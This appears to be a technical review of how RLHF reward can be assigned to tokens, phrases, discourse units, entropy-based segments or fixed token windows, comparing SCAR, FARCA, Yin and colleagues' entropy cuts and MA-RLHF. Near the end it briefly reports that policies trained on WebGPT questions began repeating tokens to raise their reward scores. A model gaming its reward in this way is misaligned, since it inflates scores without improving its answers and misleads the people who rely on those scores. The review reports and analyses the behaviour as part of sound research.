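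That still requires many reward model calls for every response, so they also limit $N$. They recommend using tokens as pieces for very short outputs, phrases for medium ones and whole sentences for long ones. Their film reviews had 16 to 24 tokens, their summaries 53, and their answers to general instructions up to 256. They think phrases make coherent units, but they choose between tokens, phrases and sentences mainly to limit computation.

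If token-level rewards become easier to obtain, there is less reason to use larger pieces. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses a reward model's gradients, which measure how its score responds to small changes in the input, to estimate each token's influence on that score. The method divides scores from process reward models among tokens, so it addresses reasoning steps and not general preferences.

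A more basic problem is that the reward model has to score incomplete text. Cao and colleagues replace missing pieces with empty spaces, so in the example the model would have to score "Despite a slow start, is superb." A reward model trained on finished responses may mark this down for bad grammar. Adding "the film" when "is superb" is already present raises the score by 0.4, and that increase could come from repairing the sentence.

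Cao and colleagues say that $v(S)$ should ideally be the average score after the policy fills in the missing parts, which would take far more compute. In *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, their co-author Zhang (2025) criticises earlier methods for scoring partial responses that are unlike the reward model's training data and presents SCAR as the solution, but SCAR also depends on scores for partial responses. The problem is probably milder with phrases than with tokens, since removing a whole phrase often leaves a grammatical sentence.

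### Results for Shapley rewards

Cao and colleagues tested SCAR with PPO on three tasks, each with its own policy and reward model. The policies ranged from GPT-2 small to OpenLLaMA with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the average score from each task's reward model on test prompts. "Even split" gives every token an equal share of the final score, and "attention" divides it according to each token's attention weight in the reward model's last layer.

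| Task | Single final reward | Even split | Attention | Shapley values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 8.48 | 9.27 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 1.60 | 1.68 | 2.85 | 4.35 |
| Helpful answers to instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 6.59 | 7.31 |

On the instruction task, the even split and the attention method both did worse than a single final reward, so the benefit of dense reward depended on how the method divided the score. These scores come from the same reward model that each policy was trained to maximize, so a higher score needn't mean better text. But language models acting as judges also preferred SCAR's summaries to those from a single final reward in 61.2% of comparisons, and its answers to instructions in 56.3%.

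These results can't be used to rank tokens, phrases and sentences, because the tasks also differ in data, models and length. Cao and colleagues compared two units on the same task only once, with summaries. Training with phrases reached about the same reward as training with tokens, but 1,000 steps took 7 GPU hours instead of 48. The comparison rests on a single run of each, because they had the resources for only one run with tokens. It suggests that using phrases instead of tokens loses little reward. Cao and colleagues didn't try an equal number of pieces cut at arbitrary points, so the comparison doesn't show whether grammatical boundaries matter.

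### Atomic facts as units of credit

*FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to atomic facts during the policy update. GPT-4o breaks a model's reasoning into atomic facts and identifies the tokens each one came from. A separate verifier checks each fact against Wikipedia passages and returns a score from −1 to 1. The method then adjusts the advantage of those tokens towards that score, more strongly when the verifier's answer depends on the most relevant piece of evidence.

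One of their experiments compares atomic facts with sentences. They kept the same facts and verifier scores but gave every token in a sentence the average of that sentence's adjusted advantages. A policy trained this way from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 24.40 on four tests of factual accuracy, compared with 25.36 when the unit was the atomic fact. Atomic facts did better on all four tests, though by less than a point on three of them.

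This comparison changes only where credit is assigned, which makes it stronger evidence about units than most in this area. However, it covers factual and mathematical reasoning, and its judgments come from a fact verifier, so it does not directly show what a reward model could learn from preferences.

### Discourse units

Linguists have another candidate, the elementary discourse unit, which is larger than most phrases and often smaller than a sentence. Rhetorical structure theory describes a text as a tree of these units, joined by relations such as cause, contrast and elaboration. *Worth Their Weights?* (2026), an evaluation of language models as discourse parsers, describes the units as roughly clause-sized. It tells models to cut at the boundaries of clauses, including subordinate and relative clauses, and of many phrases built on an infinitive or an "-ing" verb.

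Such a cut would avoid some of the problems with commas. It would split "Leaves turn yellow because chlorophyll breaks down" into two units, even though the sentence has no comma. It would keep the cities in "she moved to Lyon, Nantes, and then Lille" together, because none of them is a clause. The tree also marks which units carry the main point and which support it, and that could help decide how much each should count in a response's score.

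No published reward model that learns from preference pairs appears to use discourse units or atomic claims as its segments. Two papers come closest. Bosselut, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2018), in *Discourse-Aware Neural Rewards for Coherent Text Generation*, trained a reward on the order of sentences instead of preference pairs. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Segment-level Reward*, cut by meaning instead of punctuation, but their segments are not discourse units from a parser.

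Kim, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Align to Structure*, come closest to using discourse units in RLHF. They parse long essays into discourse trees, with units averaging 20 tokens, and look for patterns in the trees that are more typical of human writing than of machine writing. During PPO, tokens in these patterns get a small extra reward, in addition to a final score from a classifier that estimates whether a person wrote the text. The policy therefore learns to organise essays as people do, which readers may or may not prefer.

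### What a preference-trained version would need

Training a reward model on discourse units would first require a segmenter that works on chatbot responses, with their lists, code and unfinished sentences. It would have to segment both responses in every preference pair, and then every response the policy generates. *ESURF* (2025), which proposes a simpler segmenter, calls segmentation a significant bottleneck in discourse parsing. A language model could do it, but the prompt in *Worth Their Weights?* tells the model to copy out the full text word for word and add markers, so cutting a response would take roughly as long as writing it. The segmenter's accuracy would also matter, as it did for Qiu and colleagues' sentence splitter.

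The existing method needs little change to work with discourse units once a segmenter has found them. The units follow one another without gaps or overlaps, so the reward model can output a score at the end of each one and be trained with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

Atomic claims are harder to use as segments. "Marie and Pierre Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1903" makes two claims that share most of their words, so they don't have separate runs of tokens or separate endpoints. An extractor may also rewrite a claim, for example by replacing "she" with a name, and then has to trace it back to the original text. Xie and colleagues traced about 98% of facts back using GPT-4o and a set of correction rules, and they average the advantages for a token that belongs to several facts. A reward model would need a similar rule for combining overlapping scores.

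A reward model that scores claims would also need a way to score the text that isn't a claim. Xie and colleagues filter out greetings, formatting instructions and connecting phrases because they contain nothing for a fact verifier to check. But people care about tone and presentation when they choose between responses, and a model that scored only claims would have to predict those choices from the claims alone.

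## Cutting where the model is uncertain

Finding phrases, discourse units or atomic claims requires an extra tool, but Yin and colleagues get their boundaries from a language model they already have. A token starts a new segment when the model's predictive entropy (the spread of its next-token probabilities) exceeds a set cutoff. They assume that the tokens inside a unit of meaning are fairly predictable once the unit has begun, while the first token of the next unit is not. For example, a model gives "Tower" nearly all the probability after "the Eiffel", but spreads it over many possible tokens after "the Eiffel Tower".

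### The entropy rule on ten tokens

The entropy at token $t$ is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} \pi_{\text{SFT}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\, \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary of the starting model $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, and $y_{<t}$ is the response up to that token. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token, and $\log k$ when $k$ tokens are equally likely and the rest impossible.

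The meaning of an entropy cutoff of 1.75 depends on the base of the logarithm. Machine-learning software normally uses natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats. Five equally likely options then have an entropy of 1.61, just below the cutoff, and six have 1.79, just above it. With base-2 logarithms, four options would be enough to pass it.

Suppose someone asks how to hard-boil eggs and the response is "Boil eggs for nine minutes, then cool them." After "Boil eggs for", the model gives a 20% chance to "ten" and 10% to each of eight other numbers, including "nine". The entropy at "nine" is then

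$$-(0.2 \ln 0.2 + 8 \times 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.32 + 1.84 \approx 2.2$$

After "nine", the model assigns a probability of 98% to "minutes" and 2% to "to", for an entropy of 0.1. These values and the others in the table are invented.

| Token | Entropy (nats) | Starts a segment at cutoff 1.75? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boil | 2.6 | Yes (the first token always does) |
| eggs | 0.7 | No |
| for | 1.3 | No |
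| nine | 2.2 | Yes |
| minutes | 0.1 | No |
| , | 1.2 | No |
| then | 1.8 | Yes |
| cool | 1.6 | No |
| them | 0.4 | No |
| . | 1.1 | No |

The segments are "Boil eggs for", "nine minutes," and "then cool them." The last two are reasonable units, but the first ends on a stranded "for" because "nine" is hard to predict and "for" is not.

The entropy at a token depends only on the text before it, not on which token the writer chose. If the response had been "Boil eggs for nine hours", the entropy at "hours" would still be 0.1, so the mistake would be in the same segment as "nine". The rule starts a segment where many continuations were plausible, so a surprising word doesn't start one if the model was confident about what would come next.

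The rule also works without later text. As soon as the model has written "for", its next-token probabilities show that the segment is over. The sentence splitter SaT, by contrast, reads up to 48 tokens ahead. The method that first used the rule needed to be able to stop immediately.

### A rule first used for generating text

*Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for improving a language model's responses without training it. The model writes one segment, and an ordinary whole-response reward model scores the response so far. If the score reaches a target, which rises as the response gets longer, the segment stays. If the score falls short by $d$, the segment stays with probability $e^{-d/\beta}$, and otherwise the model tries again. With $\beta$ at 0.7, the value in the main experiments, a segment has a 37% chance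 of staying when the score is 0.7 below the target.

This method uses a reward model trained on finished responses to score unfinished ones, so Li and colleagues looked for stopping points where a partial response would seem reasonably complete. They credit Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), whose paper is about how models answer multiple-choice questions, with the observation that uncertainty rises at the start of a new unit. They compared entropy with two other measures of uncertainty on one example sentence and preferred entropy because it produced only a few peaks.

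Their tests on partial responses support the choice. They used pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and checked how often the reward model still scored the better response higher when given only the first part of each. Scoring at entropy cuts was more accurate than two other ways of scoring partial text, and came closest to the model's accuracy on full responses. Scores for partial responses that ended at an entropy cut also correlated strongly with scores for the full responses.

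But when Li and colleagues used a simpler rule with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, ending segments at full stops instead, every rating of the text went up slightly.

| Segments end at | Reward model score | GPT-4 rating (of 10) | Claude 3 rating (of 10) | Language model calls per response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy spikes | 12.17 | 7.66 | 8.12 | 568 |
| Full stops | 13.44 | 7.80 | 8.19 | 880 |

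They preferred cutting by entropy to cutting at full stops because it saved computation. They think the entropy segments were generally shorter, and discarding a short segment wastes less computation than discarding a long one. RLHF doesn't get this saving, because the policy writes the whole response before anything scores it. So the original experiments give no reason to expect entropy segments to beat sentences in training, although a reward model trained on the segments themselves might behave differently.

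### A frozen model places the cuts

In Li and colleagues' method, the model that writes the text also measures the uncertainty. Yin and colleagues instead measure it with a frozen copy of the starting model, which reads each finished response. This copy first cuts both responses in every preference pair, to train the reward model. Then, during PPO, it cuts every response that the policy writes.

As a result, the same response to the same prompt always has the same boundaries, and during PPO the reward model receives segments cut by the same rule as in its training. If the policy placed the cuts, they would move with every update. Policies often become more confident during reinforcement learning, so their uncertainty would cross the cutoff less often and segments would grow longer for reasons unrelated to the text.

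Using the frozen copy adds little work during PPO, because training already runs it over every response to calculate the drift penalty, and the entropies come from the same probabilities. A sentence splitter or parser would be an additional model to run. The entropy rule also needs no punctuation list, grammar or labelled boundaries. These practical advantages explain much of its appeal, regardless of what its segments correspond to.

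One drawback of the frozen copy is that its entropy measures its own uncertainty about text it didn't write. The responses in Preference-700K, the reward model's training data, come from many sources, so a spike could mark a new idea or just a style unfamiliar to the starting model. The policy's responses also become less like the starting model's during training, although the drift penalty limits this.

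### Averaging the segment scores

The reward model outputs a score at the end of each segment, and Yin and colleagues take the plain mean of these scores. Moving a boundary changes which scores are averaged, so it can change which response scores higher. Qiu and colleagues instead scored each sentence by the difference between successive outputs. When those differences are weighted equally, the intermediate outputs cancel.

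If the three egg segments score 0.2, 1.0 and 0.6, the response scores their average, 0.6. If the cutoff is raised to 2.0, "then" no longer starts a segment, so the last two segments merge. The same reward model now gives 0.2 after "for" and 0.6 after the full stop. The response scores 0.4, even though its text is unchanged, because the 1.0 after "minutes," no longer counts.

The mean gives every segment the same weight, whatever its length. This rule cuts a passage with many open choices into more segments than a passage of stock phrases with the same number of tokens, so the first passage counts for more. That may be an advantage, since the tokens that finish a stock phrase add little for a reader to judge. But the difference comes from combining this rule with the mean, and a fixed window would weight both passages equally.

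### Results on three models

Yin and colleagues first tested the rule on Phi-3-mini, then on the related Phi-3.1-mini and on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. In each case, the reward model and the policy started from the model being tested. The policies trained on prompts from UltraFeedback. Of the two win rates in the table, only the AlpacaEval rate is length-controlled.

| Model | Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
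| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | None (starting model) | 18.89% | 25.1% | 7.33 |
| | Whole response | 27.05% | 31.3% | 7.46 |
| | Token | 27.82% | 27.2% | 7.58 |
| | Entropy segment | 31.05% | 34.0% | 7.65 |
| Phi-3.1-mini | None (starting model) | 14.93% | 14.5% | 7.00 |
| | Whole response | 19.39% | 19.5% | 7.26 |
| | Token | 22.48% | 23.2% | 7.43 |
| | Entropy segment | 26.19% | 28.5% | 7.49 |
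| Llama 3, 8 billion | None (starting model) | 16.31% | 10.4% | 6.82 |
| | Whole response | 21.20% | 18.7% | 7.11 |
| | Token | 23.84% | 26.0% | 7.13 |
| | Entropy segment | 25.11% | 30.4% | 7.15 |

Entropy segments did best on all three benchmarks with all three models. Phi-3-mini had already gone through preference training, while the other two had only been trained on example answers, so the gain doesn't depend on earlier preference training.

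On AlpacaEval, entropy segments beat whole-response reward by 3.9 to 6.8 points, but with Llama they beat token rewards by only 1.3, which is less than the standard error of about 1.6 points for a win rate near 30% on 805 prompts. The reported scores also don't include the spread across repeated training runs, which can differ by more than the sampling error. Entropy segments won all nine comparisons, but these aren't independent because each policy was evaluated on all three tests. The result is closer to three wins out of three, which is easier to put down to luck.

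The choice of baselines is a larger gap in the evidence. Only the Phi-3-mini experiment included another rule that produces segments of intermediate size, the punctuation rule with its comma cuts. The other two experiments are good evidence that segments longer than a token but shorter than a whole response work better than either, but they don't show that uncertainty is the right way to choose where to cut.

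Yin and colleagues also checked whether training had damaged Phi-3-mini's other abilities. Across six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the averages for the four kinds of reward were almost the same, from 70.3 to 71.0. The exception was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy was 77.8% with whole-response reward, 84.1% with punctuation cuts, 86.7% with entropy segments and 87.3% with tokens. All three kinds of dense reward helped with mathematical reasoning here, although the policies were trained on general preferences.

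Two responses from PPO training show how segment-level and token-level scores differ. One, about earthquakes, keeps repeating its last sentence. The segment-level model gave the repeats consistently low scores, while the token-level model gave some tokens in them high scores. In the other, about Buddhism, the token-level model sometimes rewarded only a few letters of a word. Yin and colleagues picked these examples, so they illustrate the argument about incomplete units but don't show how common the problem is.

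### Choosing the cutoff

A higher cutoff produces fewer, longer segments. In the egg example, a cutoff of 1.5 would also start a segment at "cool", leaving "then" on its own. A cutoff of 2.0 would produce two segments, and 2.25 only one.

Yin and colleagues tried all four of these values with Phi-3-mini. The policy trained with a cutoff of 1.5 did clearly worse than the other three, which they attribute to segments too short to be complete in meaning. They also implemented their baselines as cutoffs, with 0 for token rewards and 1,000 for whole-response reward, so performance presumably falls again somewhere above 2.25. The sweep stops before that point, so it doesn't locate the best segment length.

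Even the length of the successful segments is uncertain. Yin and colleagues give an average of 10 to 22 tokens for cutoffs from 1.75 to 2.25, and equate this with about 3 to 7 words. English text usually has about three words for every four tokens, so 10 to 22 tokens would be roughly 8 to 16 words. One of the two figures is probably wrong. If the word count is right, the rule cuts text into phrases, but if the token count is right, many of its segments are as long as a whole sentence such as "Leaves turn yellow in autumn, when chlorophyll breaks down.", which has 11 tokens. The argument for entropy segments as a unit finer than the sentence depends on which figure is right.

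The advice from Li and colleagues fits the token count better. They suggest adjusting the cutoff until each response has 5 to 10 segments, which works out to about 13 to 26 tokens per segment for their longest responses of 128 tokens. They also end any segment that exceeds a set limit, such as 32 tokens, even if the model is not uncertain there.

No single cutoff suits every model. Yin and colleagues used 1.75 for the two Phi models and 2.0 for Llama. After a grid search, Li and colleagues chose 3.0 for an older 7-billion-parameter Llama and 2.0 for Mistral. Some models are more confident than others on any text, so the same cutoff can produce short segments with one model and long segments with another. Li and colleagues recommend counting segments to adjust for this, which takes less compute than testing a cutoff properly by training a new reward model and a new policy.

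The count is a practical target, though, and has no obvious connection to meaning. If a builder adjusts the cutoff until segments reach a convenient length, then length accounts for at least part of the result. The sweep can't separate the effect of average segment length from the effect of where the cuts fall, because every change of cutoff altered both.

### How much of the gain comes from the cuts

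Two other design choices, location-aware normalisation and even splitting, contributed to the 31.05%. Location-aware normalisation subtracts the average reward for segments at a similar point in a response and divides by the usual spread of rewards there. Even splitting shares each segment's reward equally among its tokens. Yin and colleagues replaced each choice in turn on Phi-3-mini, keeping the entropy cuts.

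| Version | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, plain | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 31.05% | 34.53% | 34.0% |
| No normalisation | 19.64% | 24.10% | 29.9% |
| Same average and spread for all segments | 17.34% | 22.11% | 31.3% |
| Average and spread of final segments only | 20.30% | 24.72% | 29.2% |
| Reward not split, other tokens get zero | 25.98% | 34.53% | 39.1% |
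| Full segment reward repeated on every token | 26.34% | 23.48% | 23.0% |
| *Whole-response reward, for comparison* | 27.05% | 29.07% | 31.3% |

All five altered versions did worse than whole-response reward on the length-controlled measure, so cutting at entropy spikes alone was not enough to produce the gain. Similarly, for sentences, averaging plain outputs did worse than whole-response reward until Qiu and colleagues added learned weights.

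Normalisation matters most. Without it, the policy did worse than one trained on whole-response reward on every measure in the table. Ordinary normalisation, which uses one average and one spread for all segments, did no better on AlpacaEval than no normalisation. Yin and colleagues explain that responses often open with a greeting or stock phrase, which gets a low score. That opening looks like a mistake when measured against the average for all segments, so the policy learns to avoid it.

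The evidence for even splitting is more mixed. Without it, the policy had the same plain win rate on AlpacaEval and did better on Arena-Hard, at 39.1% against 34.0% for the full method. But the policy without splitting also gave longer answers, and its advantage disappeared under length control.

The cuts may still have helped. Whole-response reward has a standard normalisation, and a segment method without a suitable version of it is at a disadvantage. The table shows that entropy cuts need the right accompanying techniques, but it does not show whether other cuts would do as well with the same ones.

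Yin and colleagues say they tuned the baselines "to the extent of ensuring a fair comparison", but their description of those baselines doesn't specify which normalisation the punctuation and token versions used. The punctuation version finished 5.5 points behind entropy segments on AlpacaEval, and removing location-aware normalisation from the entropy version lowered its score by 11.4 points. If the punctuation version used a less suitable normaliser, that alone could explain its deficit.

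The published settings show that the methods were treated somewhat differently. PPO limits how far the value function's estimates can move in one update, and Yin and colleagues set this limit to 0.25 for segment and token rewards but left it at the default of 0.2 for whole-response reward. They also reported results for four uncertainty cutoffs, on the same benchmarks as the main comparison, but for only one list of punctuation marks. It would have been easy to try the list without commas, and this would have tested much more directly whether cutting where the model is uncertain gives better boundaries than cutting at the ends of sentences.

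## Cutting into fixed token windows

Fixed windows cut a response after every set number of tokens, regardless of meaning. Cutting after every tenth token gives the same average segment length as an entropy cutoff tuned to average ten tokens. The argument for fixed windows is that most of the benefit of segmenting may come from having fewer, larger pieces, wherever the cuts fall.

The main evidence comes from MA-RLHF, which Chai and colleagues posted in October 2024 and published at ICLR in 2025. The method groups tokens only in the policy update. The reward model still scores whole responses, so the results can't show whether a reward model could learn good scores for fixed windows.

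### The case for counting tokens

Counting tokens needs no sentence splitter, parser or entropy calculation. Missing full stops don't affect it, and it works the same way on code, tables and any language. By contrast, when Chai and colleagues tried grammatical groups on Python programs, they had to switch to a parser made for code. On ordinary text, the parser and the language model sometimes split words into tokens differently, and training then used standard PPO instead.

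A window with a fixed number of tokens can hold different amounts of text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that "2024" can take one to four tokens, depending on the tokenizer. Tokenizers trained mostly on English also tend to use more tokens for the same sentence in other languages, so a five-token window usually holds less meaning in those languages.

Fixed windows can split words and phrases. *Judging in Latent Space* compresses a reward model's written evaluations in chunks. With a fixed chunk of eight tokens, about 142,000 of 3.4 million boundaries (4%) fell inside a word. Shifting the boundaries without changing the number of chunks reduced this to 151, and 86% of the chunks still had between 6 and 10 tokens. Similar shifts could therefore avoid nearly all split words while keeping windows roughly equal in length. Split phrases are surely much more common and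 harder to avoid.

In MA-RLHF a split word probably does little harm, because nothing scores the pieces separately. The tokens in a group only share an advantage.

### How MA-RLHF groups tokens

Macro actions, also called options, are an old idea in reinforcement learning. A macro action is a sequence of basic actions, defined by where it can start, how the agent chooses each action within it, and when it ends. In MA-RLHF, a macro action can start anywhere and the language model chooses the tokens as usual, so the designer only has to choose the rule for ending it.

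In Chai and colleagues' method, the policy writes one token at a time, and the training code groups the tokens into macro actions afterwards. If the model instead picked a whole group at once, it would need a new output layer and retraining, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{25}$ different groups of five. Even small sets of extra actions can hurt performance. In *Meta-learning how to Share Credit among Macro-Actions* (2025), a standard game-playing algorithm got much worse as the number of added macro actions grew.

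The probability of a macro action $\omega_\tau$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(\omega_\tau \mid s_\tau) = \prod_{t=t_\tau}^{t_{\tau+1}-1} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})$$

Here $t_\tau$ is the position of the group's first token and $s_\tau$ is all the text before it. The group's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. For most groups this is just the drift penalty, but the last group's reward also includes the reward model's score. The value function still estimates a value at every token, and the group's value is the average of those estimates.

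From the rewards and values, the code computes one advantage per group with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the usual method in PPO:

$$\hat A_\tau = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{\tau+l}, \qquad \delta_\tau = R_\tau + \gamma V_{\tau+1} - V_\tau$$

Each $\delta$ is a prediction error, the difference between the value of a group and the reward plus the value of the next group. In these experiments $\gamma$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.95, so the weight on each error falls by 5% with every step back towards the start of the response.

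The ten-token answer about boiling eggs splits into two groups of five: "Boil eggs for nine minutes" and ", then cool them." Suppose the value estimates average 0.3 in the first group and 0.6 in the second, the response scores 1.0, and the drift penalty is zero. The second group's advantage is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. The first group's is (0.6 − 0.3) + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.68, and all five of its tokens get that advantage. Under ordinary PPO, "nine" and "minutes" could have quite different advantages.

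A baseline normally depends only on what came before a decision, but averaging the values in a group includes estimates made partway through it, when some of its tokens are already known. Chai and colleagues also tried using only the estimate at the last token, and a weighted average that favours later tokens. The plain average gave higher reward scores, but GPT-4 rated the summaries most consistent and fluent with the last-token estimate. None of these options uses only the estimate at the start of the group, which would be the conventional baseline.

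### One clip or several

In the published formula, PPO's limit on policy changes also applies to the whole group. If each of five tokens becomes 4% more likely, the group's probability ratio is $1.04^5 \approx 1.22$, just outside the usual band of 0.8 to 1.2, although each token's own ratio of 1.04 is well inside it. Clipping by group therefore restricts the policy more than clipping by token does, and increasingly so as groups get longer.

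*ARCA* (2026), a paper on credit assignment, groups MA-RLHF with GSPO, which applies this clipping to whole responses. But MA-RLHF may be less like GSPO than its formula suggests, because the code printed in the MA-RLHF paper gives all tokens in a group the same advantage but clips each token's ratio separately. If the experiments used that code, the gains came from the shared advantages, not from clipping by group.

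### Why fewer decisions might help

Chai and colleagues explain the benefit by lower variance, starting from the simplest policy gradient, in which the final reward $R$ multiplies every token's term:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R\Big]$$

Groups of $n$ tokens leave only $T/n$ decisions, each of them closer to the reward.

This can't be the whole explanation. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the term for a group is just the sum of the terms for its tokens:

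$$\sum_{\tau} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\omega_\tau \mid s_\tau)\, R = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R$$

Grouping produces fewer but larger terms with the same total for every $n$, so it changes neither this simple gradient nor its variance. Any benefit has to come from parts of PPO that the formula leaves out, such as the value estimates and the way GAE combines them.

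GAE seems a likely source, because it applies its discount at every decision. The table shows how much of the surprise at the end of a response reaches the first token directly when $\lambda$ is 0.95. The two lengths are the average lengths of preferred responses in the summary and dialogue datasets that Chai and colleagues used.

| Tokens per group | 35-token summary | 83-token dialogue response |
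| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (ordinary PPO) | 17% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 74% | 44% |
| 10 | 86% | 66% |
| Whole response | 100% | 100% |

With single tokens, the final score has almost no direct effect on the training signal for the opening of a dialogue response, so the value function has to pass the information back. The value function is often poor early in training, so connecting the opening more directly to the final score could well speed up learning. However, relying more on the final score usually increases variance, which is the opposite of Chai and colleagues' explanation.

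A simpler way to get this effect is to raise $\lambda$ to about 0.99 in ordinary PPO, which would pass back nearly as much of the final prediction error as groups of five tokens do at 0.95. Chai and colleagues don't appear to have tried this, since they list 0.95 for every experiment.

They do offer one measurement to support their account. During training, the advantages and the estimates of total future reward both had smaller $L_2$ norms (the square root of the sum of their squares) with macro actions than with ordinary PPO. They take this as a sign of less noisy updates. But if each group of tokens contributes one advantage to the norm, groups of five would shrink it by a factor of about 2.2 even if the advantages themselves were no smaller. Their description doesn't specify whether they counted by group or by token.

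### Faster training and higher scores

Most experiments used Google's Gemma models with 2 or 7 billion parameters and groups of five tokens. The summaries are of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, and the dialogues are from HH-RLHF. Win rates are against ordinary PPO.

| Task and model | Reward score, PPO | Reward score, macro actions | GPT-4 win rate | Human win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
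| Summaries, 2 billion | 0.84 | 1.41 | 78% | 74% |
| Summaries, 7 billion | 1.90 | 2.47 | 86% | 69% |
| Dialogue, 2 billion | 1.31 | 1.55 | 58% | 52% |
| Dialogue, 7 billion | 1.05 | 1.24 | 72% | 56% |

Chai and colleagues describe the first row as a 68% improvement in reward score. The percentage isn't meaningful, because the zero point of a reward model's scale is arbitrary. Adding ten to every score would turn the same gain into 5%.

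Training was also faster with macro actions. On summaries, the 2-billion-parameter model needed about 1,700 steps to reach the score that ordinary PPO reached after 3,700. On dialogue, the smaller model needed 3,100 steps instead of 5,100, and the larger one needed 2,600 instead of 5,400. The reported overall speed-up is 1.7 to 2 times. Grouping tokens adds almost no computation, so the saving in time should be similar.

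The speed-up measures how quickly the policy learns to get higher scores from the reward model, which is not quite the same as how quickly its responses improve. On a third task, answering questions from the WebGPT dataset, policies began repeating tokens, which raised their scores, and Chai and colleagues had to stop training early. Macro actions raised the reward score on this task by only 0.02 and 0.05.

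The GPT-4 and human judgments are a better test of quality, but each win rate is based on only 50 examples, so its standard error is six or seven percentage points. The gains on summaries are too large to be chance, but the human win rates on dialogue are much less convincing. One person did most of the human judging, although three people judged the 7-billion-parameter models on these two tasks. GPT-4 and the human judges agreed on only 58% of the summary comparisons for the smaller model and 64% for the larger one.

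On summaries, training the larger model with macro actions was unstable until Chai and colleagues lowered the strength of the drift penalty from 0.05 to 0.01. It's unclear whether they did the same for ordinary PPO. If they didn't, the policy with macro actions had more freedom to drift towards high scores than the ordinary PPO policy it was compared with.

Their code-writing experiment avoids the problems with reward models and small samples. The reward came from running each program on tests, so the results are evidence about checkable tasks, not preferences. On 5,000 test problems, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 9.48% on the first attempt with macro actions and 6.98% with ordinary PPO, a difference of about 125 problems. A 2-billion-parameter model solved 5.45% with macro actions and 4.92% with ordinary PPO, a difference that could be noise.

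The method also worked on a model from another family. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 3.96 on summaries when trained with macro actions and 3.33 when trained without them. GPT-4 rated the macro-action model's summaries better in 61% of comparisons and rated 4% as ties.

### Four rules for ending a group

Chai and colleagues compared four ending rules, using the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on summaries.

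- **Fixed length.** Every group has $n$ tokens.
- **Random length.** Groups have 2, 3, 5 or 10 tokens, in shuffled order. Each length comes up three times, which covers 60 tokens, and anything left over forms one long group. The average before that point is five tokens.
- **Parse tree.** Starting from the full sentence, the rule moves down the tree until it reaches a phrase of at most about five tokens. A single token, such as a comma, joins the group before it.
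- **Perplexity.** Perplexity measures how unlikely a model finds the text so far. A group continues as long as each new token lowers the perplexity, and a token that raises it starts a new group. The frozen starting model supplies the probabilities, as it does for entropy cuts.

The perplexity rule is similar to Yin and colleagues' entropy rule but depends on which token the policy wrote. In "Boil eggs for nine hours", it would start a new group at the unlikely word "hours", where the entropy rule makes no cut.

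All four rules beat ordinary PPO. Fixed and random lengths produced the highest reward scores. When GPT-4 rated the summaries, random lengths came first for relevance, coherence and consistency, and the perplexity rule came first for fluency.

The differences between grouping rules were small compared with the gain from grouping at all. Ordinary PPO scored 0.83, while fixed groups of five scored 1.40, parse-tree groups 1.37 and perplexity groups 1.27. GPT-4 preferred the fixed and parse-tree versions to ordinary PPO 78% of the time each, and the perplexity version 72% of the time, a difference of three summaries out of 50.

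On other tasks, cutting by parse tree did slightly better than fixed windows. In dialogue its reward score was 1.64 against 1.55, and its win rate was 62% against 58%, or two more wins out of 50. In code it solved 5.56% of problems against 5.45% for groups of ten, a difference of five or six problems out of 5,000. The dialogue reward score is some evidence for Chai and colleagues' conclusion that linguistic information improves the method, but the other differences are too small to support it. The groups also differed in average length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the cuts fall.

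### How many tokens to group

Chai and colleagues then varied $n$ on summaries and dialogue, trying groups of 3, 5 and 10 tokens and a single group for the whole response. Every setting had a higher reward score than ordinary PPO, but the best one depended on the task and the measure. The single group scored highest on summaries, while groups of 10 scored highest on dialogue. When GPT-4 rated the summaries, groups of 5 gave the best balance of relevance, coherence and consistency.

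One of their examples suggests why the reward model and GPT-4 disagreed about summaries. A Reddit user asks for help with an overweight ten-year-old cat and mentions a second cat, a year younger, whose weight is normal. Ordinary PPO produced a 35-word summary that wrongly says both male and female cats are affected. The policy trained with a single group produced a 74-word run-on sentence that includes nearly every detail of the post and describes the second cat as both the same weight as the first and "completely normal weight". A reward model that favors coverage could score the longer summary highly even though it reads badly, but this is only one example.

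The single group's success is also surprising because RLOO, which treats the whole response as one decision, scored only 0.81 on summaries, about the same as ordinary PPO. Chai and colleagues note that their method approaches algorithms like RLOO as $n$ grows. But RLOO compares each response's score with the scores of other responses to the same prompt, while MA-RLHF still uses a value function as its baseline. The gap in scores may come from this difference or from how well each method was tuned.

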